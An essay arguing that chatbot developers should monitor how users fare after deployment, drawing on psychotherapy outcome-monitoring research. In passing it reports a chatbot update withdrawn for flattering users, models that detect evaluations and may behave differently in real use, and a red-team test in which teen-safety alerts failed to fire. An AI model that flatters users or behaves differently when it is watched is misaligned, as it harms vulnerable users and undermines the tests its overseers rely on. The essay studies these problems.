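# Developer self-assessment bias and the case for monitoring outcomes after AI systems are deployed

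## Outputs, outcomes and the argument from therapy to AI

An output is what a practitioner or system produces, such as an hour of therapy or a chatbot's reply. An outcome is what then happens to the person who receives it, such as a change in their symptoms, safety, finances or work. Whoever produces an output can usually inspect it but learns much less about the outcome. Psychotherapy researchers have studied this gap for more than two decades. Many recommend routine outcome monitoring, in which a clinic measures each patient's state at regular intervals with a standard questionnaire, because therapists tend to overestimate how well their patients are doing. A similar argument applies to companies that build AI systems, which reach millions of people and seldom learn how those people fare.

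In *What Your Therapist Doesn't Know*, the psychologist Tony Rousmaniere (2017) describes a patient he calls June, who came to him with anxiety, depression and social isolation. She practised the skills he taught her and told him after each session that the therapy was helpful. She also filled in a short survey before each session, and software graphed her answers. Rousmaniere did not look at the graph at first because June seemed to be doing well. When he did, he found a red alert. Her symptoms had not improved since the first session, and the software rated her at high risk of deterioration and suicide. He suspected a fault in the software. Then he asked June how she herself was doing, rather than how the skills were working, and after a silence she said she thought she was worse.

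June may have been sincere in praising the sessions, but she was rating the output, and a patient can find the sessions good while her life gets worse. The story comes from an advocate of outcome measurement, who changed some details for privacy, so it illustrates the distinction but doesn't show how common such cases are. A user who clicks a thumbs-up under a chatbot's reply is also rating an output.

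*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) includes, among the problems that surface after release, a case in which an airline was liable for bad advice its chatbot gave a passenger. The output was the chatbot's reply, and the outcome was whatever the passenger did and paid because of it, outside the conversation. The airline was the deployer, the company that offers an AI model to users in a product. The developer is the company that builds the model, and one company may be both.

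### The argument in four steps

The case for carrying outcome monitoring over from therapy to AI runs like this:

1. Practitioners misjudge their results, mostly in their own favour.
2. Feedback on outcomes improves care, above all where a case is going badly.
3. AI developers are in a similar position.
4. So AI developers need monitoring that does not rest on their own judgment.

Researchers can test the claim about practitioners by comparing what therapists believe with questionnaire results. Self-assessment bias is the tendency to rate one's own performance or results more favourably than measurement supports. Walfish and colleagues (2012), in *An investigation of self-assessment bias in mental health providers*, asked clinicians to rank their skill against their peers' and to estimate how many of their clients got better or worse, and found optimistic answers to both questions. The two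 questions should be kept separate, because a therapist could be modest about her rank in the profession and still fail to notice that a client is getting worse.

The claim about feedback is also a factual one. Progress feedback means giving the questionnaire results to the clinician, the patient or both while the treatment can still change. More elaborate systems compare a patient's scores with the progress of similar patients, and flag the patient as "not on track" when the scores fall well short. Some add clinical support tools, which are extra questions and suggestions to help the clinician find out what is going wrong. Feedback can be expected to help most in failing cases, because a clinician who learns that a patient is doing fine has nothing to correct. In *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes*, de Jong, Douglas and colleagues (2024) found average effects ranging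 from negligible to medium across the published meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies.

The analogy between developers and therapists can be tested only in part, by checking whether developers overrate how their systems perform. The rest depends on which similarities one thinks matter. Both groups see their outputs far better than their outcomes, and both have reasons to believe that their work is going well. But a therapist treats a modest number of people for a stated problem, so there is something specific to ask about each week. People use a general-purpose chatbot for recipes, tax questions or company, and no single questionnaire fits all of these uses. Other differences favour the developer. Therapists work in private, while a developer may have a record of every conversation and can change the system for all its users at once. Monitoring might therefore do less for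 AI than it does for therapy, or a good deal more.

The argument's final step is to recommend that people outside the company see the warnings, which goes beyond usual practice in therapy. In June's case the patient supplied the scores and a fixed rule raised the alert, so the warning did not depend on the therapist's impression of her. It was still up to the therapist whether to look at the warning, believe it and act on it. A developer could similarly build an excellent monitoring dashboard that nobody checks. Someone might therefore agree that a rule should raise the alarm but reject the recommendation that outsiders see it.

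### Deterioration and reliable change

Questionnaire scores wobble. A person whose condition has not changed at all will give slightly different answers on Tuesday and on Friday, so a worse score need not mean a worse patient. Jacobson and Truax (1991), in *Clinical Significance*, proposed the test that most of this research uses, the reliable change index. It divides the change in a person's score by the standard error of the difference, which is the spread of changes one would see from measurement error alone:

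standard error of the difference = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability) × √2

In the worked example, the scores have a standard deviation of 7.5 and the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.80, where 1 would mean perfectly repeatable scores. That gives 7.5 × √0.20 × √2 = 4.74. An imaginary patient moves from 32.5 to 47.5 on a scale where higher is better. Dividing this 15-point change by 4.74 gives an index of 3.16. An index beyond 1.96 in either direction would occur less than 5% of the time if nothing had really changed, so this patient has changed reliably. On this scale, any change of more than about 9.3 points would count as reliable.

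By the same test, a patient has deteriorated if their score worsens by more than the questionnaire's measurement error can explain. *Using progress feedback to improve outcomes and reduce drop-out* (de Jong, Conijn and colleagues, 2021) counts a rise of 14 points or more as deterioration on the OQ-45, a 45-question survey on which higher scores mean more distress. A patient who starts at 70 would have to reach at least 84 to meet this standard.

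Reliable change is a weaker finding than recovery, for which Jacobson and Truax add a separate cut-off. One version of the cut-off is halfway between the average score of people with the problem and the average of people without it. In their example, these averages are 40 and 60, so the cut-off is 50. The imaginary patient has improved reliably but, at 47.5, is still below the cut-off.

The index also leaves many people unclassified, which matters most when counting failures. McAleavey (2022), in *One in five, not one in 17, youth patients deteriorate during psychotherapy*, reworked a meta-analysis of therapy for depressed children and adolescents in which 54% of patients had reliably improved and 6% had reliably deteriorated. If changes in score follow a bell curve, those percentages imply an average improvement of 2.23 and a standard deviation of 2.70, in units of the standard error of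 the difference. Measurement error has a standard deviation of 1 in the same units, so removing it leaves a standard deviation of √(2.70² − 1²), or about 2.50, for the true changes. About 19% of patients would then have truly deteriorated.

So the same data yield 6% or 19%. McAleavey's figure relies on the bell-curve assumption and includes patients who got only slightly worse. He counts them deliberately, because he thinks nobody should become more depressed during treatment. Neither figure is clearly wrong, but since the choice of threshold can change the result threefold, there is good reason to choose it before seeing the results.

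Of the control-group patients, who did not receive the psychotherapy under study, 13% reliably deteriorated, more than twice the share among patients who received it. People get worse for many reasons, so a patient who deteriorates during therapy has not necessarily deteriorated because of it. The same is true of someone who is worse off after a month of talking to a chatbot. To draw conclusions about causes, researchers need to compare groups, and they mostly report these comparisons in two forms.

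### Effect size and odds ratio

The usual measure for scores is the effect size d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. Suppose distress scores at the start of treatment have a standard deviation of 20 points. Patients whose therapists receive feedback improve by 13 points on average, and patients in the control group improve by 10. Then d = (13 − 10) / 20 = 0.15. By a common convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores are bell-shaped, a d of 0.15 means that the average patient in the feedback group does better than roughly 56% of the control group. If feedback made no difference, that figure would be 50%.

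Jacobson and Truax point out two ways that the effect size d can mislead. First, it depends on how much people vary, so a weight-loss treatment that takes off a trivial two pounds could have a large effect size if everyone lost nearly the same amount. Second, comparing averages hides the variation between patients, which matters to anyone looking for harm. An average gain of three points may mean that everybody gained three, or that most people gained six while some got much worse.

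For events that either happen or do not, such as dropping out of treatment, researchers often report an odds ratio. The odds are the number of people with the event divided by the number without it. In a training exercise from Cochrane (2022), an organisation that reviews medical evidence, 2 of 10 treated people and 5 of 10 people in the control group have the event. The odds are 2/8 = 0.25 and 5/5 = 1, so the odds ratio is 0.25. The risks are 20% and 50%, so the risk ratio is 0.4. Readers often mistake an odds ratio for a risk ratio and so overestimate the effect. The mistake matters less when the event is rare, because the odds and the risk are then nearly equal. In another Cochrane example, 5 of 65 people have a headache, which gives a risk of 0.077 and odds of 0.083, while 130 of 165 people are still awake, which gives a risk of 0.79 and odds of 3.71.

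An odds ratio of 1 means no difference between the groups. As Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024) note in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, whether a value above 1 is good or bad depends on the event and on which group goes on top of the fraction. De Jong and colleagues (2021) put the control group on top in their meta-analysis, so a value above 1 means that dropout was lower with feedback. On average, 24.5% of control patients dropped out, against 20.9% of patients in the feedback groups, and the pooled odds ratio was 1.19. This differs from the 1.23 those two averages would give because a meta-analysis calculates a ratio for each study and then takes a weighted average. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 1.03 to 1.38. This range excludes 1, so the result is statistically significant, but at the lower end the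 benefit would be very slight.

### What post-deployment monitoring covers

The vocabulary is newer in AI. NIST AI 800-4, a report by Rao and colleagues that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2026, draws on three workshops with more than 250 participants and a review of 87 papers. It defines "post-deployment" as the period after an AI system goes into at least partial operation, and "monitoring" as any type of measurement, continuous or not, so a single survey of users would count. But the report covers only the AI system and the components that interact with it directly, and excludes societal indicators and broader economic trends.

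They sort monitoring into six categories. The last column below applies the distinction between outputs and outcomes to them.

| Category | What it measures | Output or outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system's functions and features still work as intended | Output |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure delivers a consistent service | Neither |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact, including the quality and transparency of what it produces | Mostly output, partly outcome |
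| Security | Where the system is open to attack and misuse | Neither |
| Compliance | Whether the system adheres to laws, standards and guidelines | Neither |
| Large-scale impacts | System properties with wide downstream effects, for example on human flourishing | Outcome |

Large-scale impacts is the only category aimed directly at outcomes, and even it is defined in terms of measuring properties of the system. Human factors monitoring can also cover some outcomes, such as how using a system changes people's behaviour, a question that workshop participants raised. Asking a user a month later whether their debts have grown or their symptoms have worsened would fit the purpose of the large-scale category, but it would be at the edge of the report's scope. A developer could do functionality, operational, security and compliance monitoring thoroughly and still not know how its users are doing.

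People disagree about how developers should respond. Barkham, De Jong and colleagues (2023), in *Routine Outcome Monitoring (ROM) and Feedback*, recommend routine measurement in psychotherapy, and the equivalent for AI would be to measure how every case turns out. Some would instead rely on testing and expert review and collect less data about users, while others want monitoring that outsiders can check. Much of the disagreement is about facts: whether practitioners misjudge their cases and developers misjudge their systems, whether feedback improves outcomes and helps failing cases most, whether conversation records can reveal harm to users, and whether rules can replace judgment in triggering alarms.

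## The case for measuring how every case turns out

The psychologist Michael Lambert thinks therapists should measure every patient's progress at every session, because they have trouble noticing when a case is failing. He gives several reasons in *Progress Feedback and the OQ-System* (2015). People in most trades overrate their work when nobody tells them how it turned out. Therapists also need some optimism, since so much of what happens to a patient is outside the therapist's control. Patients hide bad reactions during sessions. Asking about every part of a patient's life each week would leave little time for therapy. Even a therapist who had all the facts would have to compare the patient's progress with that of hundreds of similar patients, which is easy for a computer and very hard for a person.

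On this view, asking therapists to reflect harder on their cases won't help much, because they would be reflecting on the same doubtful impressions. When Lambert's group asked therapists to predict which patients would end up worse, the therapists correctly named one of the 40 who did. Lambert therefore wants the evidence to come from the patient, with a rule fixed in advance for when it is alarming. Without such a rule, a hopeful therapist could explain away almost any bad score as a hard week.

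Even well-tested treatments fail some patients. In clinical trials, where supervised therapists treat carefully selected patients, about 35% to 40% of patients get no benefit and perhaps 5% to 10% get worse, according to Lambert's *Presidential address* (2007). A trial can show that a treatment works on average, but the therapist still needs to know whether it is working for a particular patient. The questionnaire used to check this takes about five minutes. The review *Maximizing Psychotherapy Outcome beyond Evidence-Based Medicine* proposes making such feedback a standard of practice. *Routine Outcome Monitoring* (Barkham, de Jong and colleagues, 2023) presents it as a routine that suits any school of therapy, in which therapists collect the data, share it with the patient and act on it. Lambert is a partner in the company that sells his system, and he reports larger benefits than independent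 researchers have usually found.

### The Outcome Questionnaire system

Lambert's system grew out of a consulting job with a large managed-care company. The company wanted to know how its patients were doing so its case managers could concentrate on those who were not responding and leave alone the therapists whose patients were. He began developing the questionnaire, the OQ-45, in 1992.

Its 45 items cover distress (mostly depression and anxiety), relationships, functioning at work, school or home, and wellbeing. The patient rates how often each item, such as "I feel blue", applied over the past week, from "never" (0 points) to "almost always" (4 points). The nine positive items, such as "I am a happy person", are scored in reverse. Totals range from 0 to 180, and higher scores are worse. Non-patients average about 45 and outpatients about 81. A score of 63 or below, within one standard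 deviation of the non-patient average, counts as normal functioning.

ADAMH Franklin's *OQ 45.2 Cheat Sheet* (2020), a guide for clinicians from a county mental health board in Ohio, lists five items to follow up individually whatever the total score. These include suicidal thoughts and needing alcohol or drugs to get going. The total is valid only if the patient has answered at least 41 items.

The system judges whether a score is worrying by comparing it with an expected recovery curve, the usual course of earlier patients who started at a similar level. Lambert and two colleagues built the curves from the session-by-session scores of 11,492 patients in university counselling centres, outpatient clinics, private practices and other settings. Very high and very low starting scores were too rare for each to have its own curve, so the researchers sorted the patients into 50 bands by starting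 score, with at least 220 patients in each. They then fitted a statistical model that estimated the typical course for each band and how much patients varied around it. The model could handle missed questionnaires and treatments of different lengths. Patients improved fastest in the early sessions, so the expected curve drops steeply at first and then flattens out.

At each session, software checks the new score against the curve and sends the therapist a coloured message:

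| Signal | Where the score falls | Message to the therapist |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | Far better than expected | The patient will probably leave with a good outcome |
| Green | Within the expected range | Carry on |
| Yellow | Among the worst 15% for similar patients, but not the worst 10% | Attend to this patient's progress |
| Red | Among the worst 10% | The therapy may be heading for failure, so consider a different course |

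Yellow and red both mean the patient is not on track. The yellow line is roughly 14 points above the expected score, though the distance varies with the patient's starting level. Lambert chose 10% for the red line partly because about 10% of patients deteriorate in therapy.

Barkham and colleagues also describe alarm rules that clinicians work out by reasoning, such as an alarm for any worsening beyond the reliable change threshold. A newer system, the Trier Treatment Navigator, predicts each patient's course from the most similar earlier patients instead of using bands.

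### From an alarm to a response

Suppose a client scores 82 when she starts therapy and 97 by session four. She has worsened by 15 points, which is past the 14-point threshold for reliable change. If she left treatment now, she would count as deteriorated.

The recovery curve is a separate test, and it can raise an alarm sooner. Suppose similar patients average 77 at session three and 76 at session four. If our client scored 92 at session three, she was only 10 points worse than at the start, which could be measurement error. But she was already 15 points above the expected score, probably enough for a yellow signal. By session four the gap is 21 points. A client who stayed at 82 for months could also trigger an alarm without getting worse, because similar patients would have improved by then.

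The client's 15 points only just pass the threshold of 14, which depends on how researchers measure the questionnaire's reliability. Non-patients' scores have a standard deviation of 18.57, and the reliability is 0.93 when measured by how well the items agree with one another. Jacobson and Truax's formula then gives a threshold of 1.96 × 18.57 × √0.07 × √2, or about 13.6. But when untreated people fill in the questionnaire twice, three weeks apart, the reliability is only 0.84, and the same formula gives 20.6. That is probably too strict, because some people really do change in three weeks, but the client's 15 points are still weaker evidence than the threshold of 14 suggests.

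The alarms are also often wrong about how a case will end. Lambert reports that they catch about 88% of patients who go on to deteriorate, but that only about a fifth of the patients they flag deteriorate. A red signal is therefore a reason to ask more questions, which is what the clinical support tools are for.

The main tool is a second questionnaire, the Assessment for Signal Clients, which patients fill in only after an alarm. Its 40 items cover the relationship with the therapist, the patient's motivation, support from other people and stressful events. It has no total score, but each area has its own cut-off, and so does each item, because a single answer is often easier to act on. If a patient gives a low rating to "My therapist seems glad to see me", the therapist might start with a warmer greeting. The tools also include a decision tree and a list of possible changes to the treatment.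 Lambert finds that about a third of off-track patients have problems inside the therapy, a third outside it, and a third in all four areas.

He gives the example of a student who kept asking her therapist, an older man, for his opinion on wedding gowns. The therapist first thought she was avoiding her fears about marriage. Then her scores triggered an alarm, and the second questionnaire showed a problem with social support. The therapist realised that her parents disapproved of her fiancé, and that her mother used every conversation about the wedding to raise doubts. He suggested a joint session with the parents. The questionnaires had given him a reason to doubt his first interpretation, although none of this appeared in them directly.

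A therapist who changes a treatment plan also needs to know whether the change helped. Barkham and colleagues describe a 22-year-old woman, whom they call Samira, who was in treatment for trauma after a violent attack in her home and had begun to clean compulsively. Her anxiety score fell a little at first, but by session five it had risen far enough to set off an alarm. Samira and her therapist worked out that cleaning, and talking about the cleaning in therapy, helped her avoid the traumatic memory. They agreed on a new plan that included less cleaning and writing about the attack. Her scores then fell back into the expected range around session 16. If they had stayed high, the therapist would have known to try something else.

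### The Partners for Change system

The psychologist Barry Duncan and his colleagues developed a much shorter alternative. *The Partners for Change Outcome Management System (PCOMS)* (Duncan and Reese, 2015) describes two scales of four items each. The Outcome Rating Scale measures the outcome, which is how the client is doing personally, in the family, socially and overall. The Session Rating Scale measures the output, which is the client's working relationship with the therapist. A client like June would probably score badly on the first scale and well on the second.

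Scores on the outcome scale run from 0 to 40 (Pabau, *Free outcome rating scale template*), and higher scores are better. Duncan and Reese put the clinical cut-off at 25 and the threshold for reliable change at 6 points. They also use expected courses of change to identify clients who are not responding.

Partners for Change differs from Lambert's system mainly in how the scores are used. An OQ-45 report goes to the therapist, who may or may not discuss it with the patient. In Partners for Change, the therapist and client go over the scores together in the session, and the client explains what the marks refer to in her own life. A low mark for family might refer to a divorce for one client and a sick child for another. The drawback of this flexibility is that four items hold less information than 45, and the two questionnaires agree only moderately, with an average correlation of 0.62.

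Clients might also give inflated ratings when their therapist is present. Reese and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning clients to complete the Session Rating Scale in front of the therapist, in private or anonymously, and found no difference in the scores. Duncan, like Lambert, earns money from his system.

### Feedback intervention theory

The psychologists Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi proposed feedback intervention theory in 1996 to explain why feedback sometimes changes what people do and sometimes doesn't. According to the theory, people compare feedback with a goal or standard, and they act only when they notice a gap between the two. They can close the gap by changing their behaviour, lowering the standard, giving up on it, or deciding that the feedback is wrong.

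If the theory is right, feedback in therapy should help mainly when a case is failing and the therapist believes otherwise. *Feedback to clinicians*, a 2005 review by Sapyta, Riemer and Bickman, reports the clearest benefit for clients who are doing badly, as expected. Partners for Change fits the theory less well, because its benefits do not seem to come mainly from failing cases. It may work differently, perhaps by getting therapists and clients to talk about progress.

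Some evidence suggests that warnings change what therapists expect. In a trial that de Jong and colleagues describe, therapists estimated each patient's chance of reliable improvement at sessions one, five and ten. Those who received no feedback were too optimistic every time, while those who received warning signals and support tools had lowered their expectations by session ten.

But a therapist can also reject the feedback. Barkham and colleagues report that patients improved more slowly when their therapists tended to trust their own opinion over information from others. And if a therapist accepts that a case is failing but doesn't know what to do, the warning may only demoralise them. This is the main argument for adding support tools to warnings. The theory also implies that a dashboard of average scores will not prompt action unless somebody has first decided what the scores should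 be.

### Translating the system to AI

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, come close to asking for outcome monitoring of chatbots. A folie à deux is a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. These psychiatrists and AI researchers worry that something similar can develop between a chatbot and a vulnerable user over a long exchange, and two of them have seen patients in British clinics whose cases seemed to fit. They argue that content filters catch openly harmful messages, such as explicit talk of suicide, but miss the gradual changes that come earlier. They want developers to monitor mental-health risks after release, even for products with no clinical purpose, and to share safety data with regulators and researchers. Three of the co-authors work for Microsoft AI or Google DeepMind. They do not propose sending users a regular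 questionnaire, as a full translation of Lambert's system would.

A monitoring system for a chatbot that many people use for emotional support could start with a brief, repeated questionnaire. Every two weeks, for example, the app could ask consenting users four questions about their mood, relationships, daily life and general wellbeing. The questions should be about users' lives, not the chatbot's helpfulness. The developer would have to explain what the answers were for. Barkham and colleagues note that some therapy patients suspect clinics of using questionnaires to evaluate the service rather than to help them, and users could easily suspect a technology company of the same.

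The second part is an expected course, a curve built from earlier users' scores. A large developer could gather more starting scores in a day than Lambert's group had in total, but it would still have to wait for the follow-up answers. Until then it could use a simple reliable-change rule. A more serious problem is that the curve would miss a harm that nearly everyone shares, because it only picks out people who are doing unusually badly. If the chatbot made most people slightly lonelier, the expected course would slope towards loneliness, and a user who followed it would count as on track. To detect that kind of harm, the developer would need to compare users with similar people who do not use the chatbot.

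The alarm is easy to copy, since the developer only has to fix a threshold before seeing the results, but the number of alarms could be hard to handle. Lambert estimates that between 20% and 40% of therapy patients go off track at some point. If even 1% of a million users did, 10,000 people would need a response. A developer could also set alarms for patterns across many users, which would produce fewer warnings but could miss individuals.

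Somebody then has to respond. De Jong and colleagues note that in one trial, a third of the clinicians never opened a feedback report, even though they knew their patients. An alarm that goes to a whole department is even easier to ignore, so the developer should name a person who must answer it and who has the authority to change the product. That person would be like the case managers at the company Lambert advised, who monitored many cases that other people were treating.

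Most flagged users would first get an automatic set of further questions, equivalent to the clinical support tools. These could help establish whether the trouble came from the conversations themselves or from something else, such as a lost job. The scoring would need some changes because a poor relationship with the therapist is a warning sign in therapy, but a very close relationship with a chatbot may also be a warning sign. Dohnány and colleagues link emotional dependence on chatbots to isolation and worse outcomes.

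The last part is checking that the response worked. A better score at the next survey is not enough evidence, because people tend to set off alarms when they are at their worst, and many would have recovered somewhat anyway. In Lambert's early trials, off-track patients had worsened by about 10 points on average when the alarm fired. Patients whose therapists never saw the alarm then also improved, and finished only slightly worse than they had started. A developer can test a response more easily than a single therapist can, by randomly assigning flagged users to one of two responses and comparing their later scores.

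### Where the translation is hard

Therapy patients usually share a goal with their therapist, but most chatbot users have not agreed on one with anyone. Dohnány and colleagues cite estimates that between 2% and 24% of use is for companionship, emotional support or relationship advice, and note that a person may drift from one kind of use to another. Someone who came for help with a spreadsheet may be talking about a divorce a month later. The developer could let users name their own goals, much as Partners for Change does, but that would make users harder to compare. It could instead monitor only products or features with an obvious purpose, but it would then miss people who use a general chatbot for the same thing.

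The recovery curves for therapy also depend on a clear starting point, since they begin with a score at intake and count sessions from there. A chatbot user may have been talking to the system for a year before the first survey, so the starting score would already include any effect the chatbot has had. Sessions are a poor unit too, because one user may send a single message a week and another may carry on the same conversation for days. Calendar time would work better, with a first survey when someone opens an account or turns on a new feature, though it is too late to get a clean starting point for existing users.

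The most worrying cases may be the users who stop responding. A therapist can phone a patient who misses an appointment, but when a chatbot user disappears, the developer usually can't tell whether they solved their problem, switched to a competitor or ended up in hospital. If people in crisis are less likely to fill in a survey, the average score will look better than it should, and sending the survey to more users won't correct the bias. The developer could ask users at sign-up for permission to contact them after they leave, then work hard to reach a random sample of those who leave.

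Dohnány and colleagues propose another way to hear about some of these cases, a central platform where users, teachers and therapists could report harm from any chatbot. It would be modelled on Britain's "yellow card" scheme for the side effects of medicines. A therapist could report harm to a patient who had deleted the app months before. But the number of reports would not show how common the harm was, because an unknown number of cases would go unreported.

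## The case for relying on testing and expert review, and for collecting less

Someone can accept that therapists should measure their patients' progress and still think that AI developers should not survey their users. One reason is that developers seem to have better checks on their work than any therapist working alone. Another is that tracking how users fare could harm them too much, above all by reducing their privacy. These reasons are independent, so a person who distrusts company testing may still want companies to hold less data.

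### Checks that a lone therapist lacks

Unlike a therapist, who can't try out a session before the patient arrives, a developer can test a model before release. It can also ask specialists to attack the model, offer it to a few users first, and compare it with the previous version on live traffic. These checks concern things the developer controls, while an outcome score also reflects things it doesn't. A company can fix a reply that gives the wrong dose of a medicine, but it can't fix a user's divorce, and both can lower the score.

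Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), most of whom are Google employees, describe how such testing works for health questions in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*. Nobody can test every conversation, so they begin by choosing "critical user journeys", the tasks that matter most to a given kind of user. In one, a member of the public types in a list of symptoms. The main danger is that the reply overlooks a symptom that needs urgent care, though an alarmist reply can also do harm by frightening people needlessly. Testers grade the replies for accuracy, safety and usefulness, because a reply can do well on one and badly on another, as when it gives accurate details that help someone harm themselves.

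The grading uses three methods. Benchmarks are exams with fixed answers, such as medical licensing tests, and are cheap to run in bulk. Automated graders are separate AI models, preferably from a different family, that score free-text replies against written rules. Human experts review a smaller number of replies, and their judgments are also used to check the automated graders. Clinicians and developers agree on pass marks for each product based on its risks.

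Such tests can show that a model has medical knowledge and that a new version is no worse than the last, but they show much less about outcomes. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues consider benchmarks insufficient for validating real-world performance, partly because the questions can leak into a model's training data. Real users also ask different questions from those in the tests. The safety grade comes closest to measuring an outcome, since the grader considers what a user might do after reading the reply, but this is a prediction about an imaginary user. Rao and colleagues add that the same prompt can produce different replies, and that some models can detect an evaluation and so may behave differently in real use.

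Testing can also miss rare failures by chance. If a model gives a dangerous reply in one of every 10,000 conversations, a test of 4,000 typical prompts has about a one-in-three chance of producing any, since 1 − 0.9999^4,000 ≈ 0.33. A service with a million conversations a day would produce about 100 dangerous replies daily. Testers can improve their chances of finding a failure by targeting likely weak points, but the failure rate they measure then no longer estimates the rate in ordinary use.

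Red-teamers look for a system's weak points by trying to make it fail. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) lists a network of red-teamers among the company's safety measures, along with rewards for people who report bugs and collaborations with government testing institutes in the United States and Britain. Outsiders can also test a product without the developer's help once it is on sale. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers sent more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a teen version of ChatGPT in August 2026. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay, as advertised. But the testers also discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no alerts arrived. These tests are good evidence that a safeguard can fail, and they required no data about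 real teenagers. They can't show how many teenagers have had such conversations without an alert, or what happened to those teenagers afterward.

### Gradual release and live comparison

Some failures appear only in real use, so developers often release a system in stages. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues mention silent shadow trials, in which the system runs alongside clinicians' usual work but nobody acts on its output, and pilots, in which a few clinics use it in patient care. In a staged rollout, a company opens the system to a small share of its users, checks for problems, and then widens access or withdraws the new version.

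Releasing a new version in stages limits how many people a bad one can reach, and it works well for failures that show up quickly. But if a chatbot gradually makes some people more isolated over six months, a two-week trial on 1% of users will end long before the harm is visible. A longer trial would miss it too unless somebody asked those users about their lives.

Live version comparison, or A/B testing, is the most powerful of these methods. The company randomly assigns some users to the new version and others to the old one, then compares the two groups. Because the assignment is random, any difference too large to be luck probably comes from the version. Therapy researchers run the same kind of experiment with far fewer people.

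The weakness of these live tests is that companies usually compare versions by how much people like the output or use the product. OpenAI listed such measures in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), including thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between two replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. These comparisons favour versions that people enjoy. OpenAI had to withdraw a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because it flattered users, although the update had done well in its live test.

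User ratings have the same weakness when a company collects them outside an experiment. They arrive within minutes and take users almost no effort, but someone who receives bad tax advice may be pleased with it until the tax office finds the mistake. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues think complaints and reports of serious incidents are unlikely to be enough on their own for health AI.

A company could use live comparison to measure outcomes, for example by asking people in both groups about their mood a month later. With about 6,300 respondents in each group, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations, which is far too small for most therapy trials to find. The comparison would still miss any harm that both versions cause equally.

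How well testing can replace outcome measurement depends on how closely good outputs are tied to good outcomes. For a drug dose or a filing deadline the tie is close, and an expert who knows the right answer knows most of what matters. With companionship, though, a reviewer might find every reply in a six-month exchange kind and sensible while the user gradually stops seeing friends. Even Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues, most of whom work at a developer, do not think testing before release is enough. They want active monitoring afterwards, and in the long term they want it to cover health outcomes, though they expect privacy to be one of the obstacles.

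### Intimate records

Privacy is the main reason for wanting developers to collect less. People tell chatbots things they would tell few other people, and companies already scan and sometimes read those conversations. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems analyse what users write and how they behave for signs of violence or other banned activity. When the systems flag an account, trained staff read the conversation in context and look for patterns over time. Serious cases are investigated further. If staff conclude that there is an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI notifies the police, even if the user has not named a target, method or date.

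OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not give the countries involved, the number of arrests or the number of conversations behind the total. It did link to a news report about a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer. Investigators accused him of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

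If the accusation is true, reading private messages may have saved a child's life. Even then, the lawyer may be right about the records, which would mean investigators judged a man on half of a conversation.

Governments also press companies to monitor more closely. After ministers told OpenAI that no community should have to face a tragedy like the one they had met to discuss, the company promised in a letter to a Canadian minister to keep strengthening its referral procedure. Governments can also request records themselves. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page reports 146 government requests for content in the first half of 2026, 620 for other data and 28 emergency requests. These numbers are small for a service with hundreds of millions of users, but a company can hand over only the records it has kept.

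Unlike these examples, outcome monitoring is meant to help the people it measures. But it could create another sensitive record, such as a year of fortnightly mood scores attached to a name, and whoever holds that record next might use it for a different purpose.

The bankruptcy of Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters that include therapists and doctors, illustrates this worry. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) notes that the company holds private conversations about users' mental health, relationships and emotional struggles. In November 2026 it offered these for sale along with the rest of its platform. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reported that the sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to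 minors. It also included location-related data and the company's internal risk scores for users it had flagged. If a company in this position also kept outcome scores, it could sell those too.

The first bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, was formed the day before Character.AI selected it, and its proposed contract put no limits on what it could do with the data. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected, arguing that Character.AI had promised users not to sell their data. Oregon's attorney general also obtained a court-appointed monitor to review the proposed sale, according to *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026).

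The company disputes this picture in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), denying that it is selling user data to a data buyer. Smirks and Pangs, which won the auction with a bid of over $32 million, will run the platform and receive its records so that people can keep their accounts and chat histories. The accounts and data of under-18s will not be transferred. Excluding them meets much of the objection, but perhaps not all of it, because the states also want to protect messages that today's adults wrote as minors. The court has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

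### How little data would be enough

Supporters of outcome monitoring can reply that it needs far less data than these companies already hold. A mood survey doesn't require anyone to read or store conversations, and it doesn't have to include every user. If 5% of users are getting worse, a random sample of 2,000 can estimate that share to within about one percentage point, whether the service has a million users or 500 million. The company could ask those people for consent and store their answers apart from their accounts, under a random code whose key is held by an outside body. After matching each person's first survey to the second, the company could delete the individual answers and keep only the totals. Where conversation records are necessary, privacy-preserving analysis can reduce how much of them people read.

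These protections also limit what monitoring can do. People in crisis may refuse consent, and a sample of 2,000 leaves everyone else without an alarm. If the company can't trace an answer to an account, it also can't contact a person who is getting worse. Lambert designed his system to find such people. A developer can learn whether its product harms people from anonymous samples, but it needs records with names attached to help each of them. The privacy objection is therefore much stronger against individual alarms than against surveys of the whole user population.

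### Chilled use and survey fatigue

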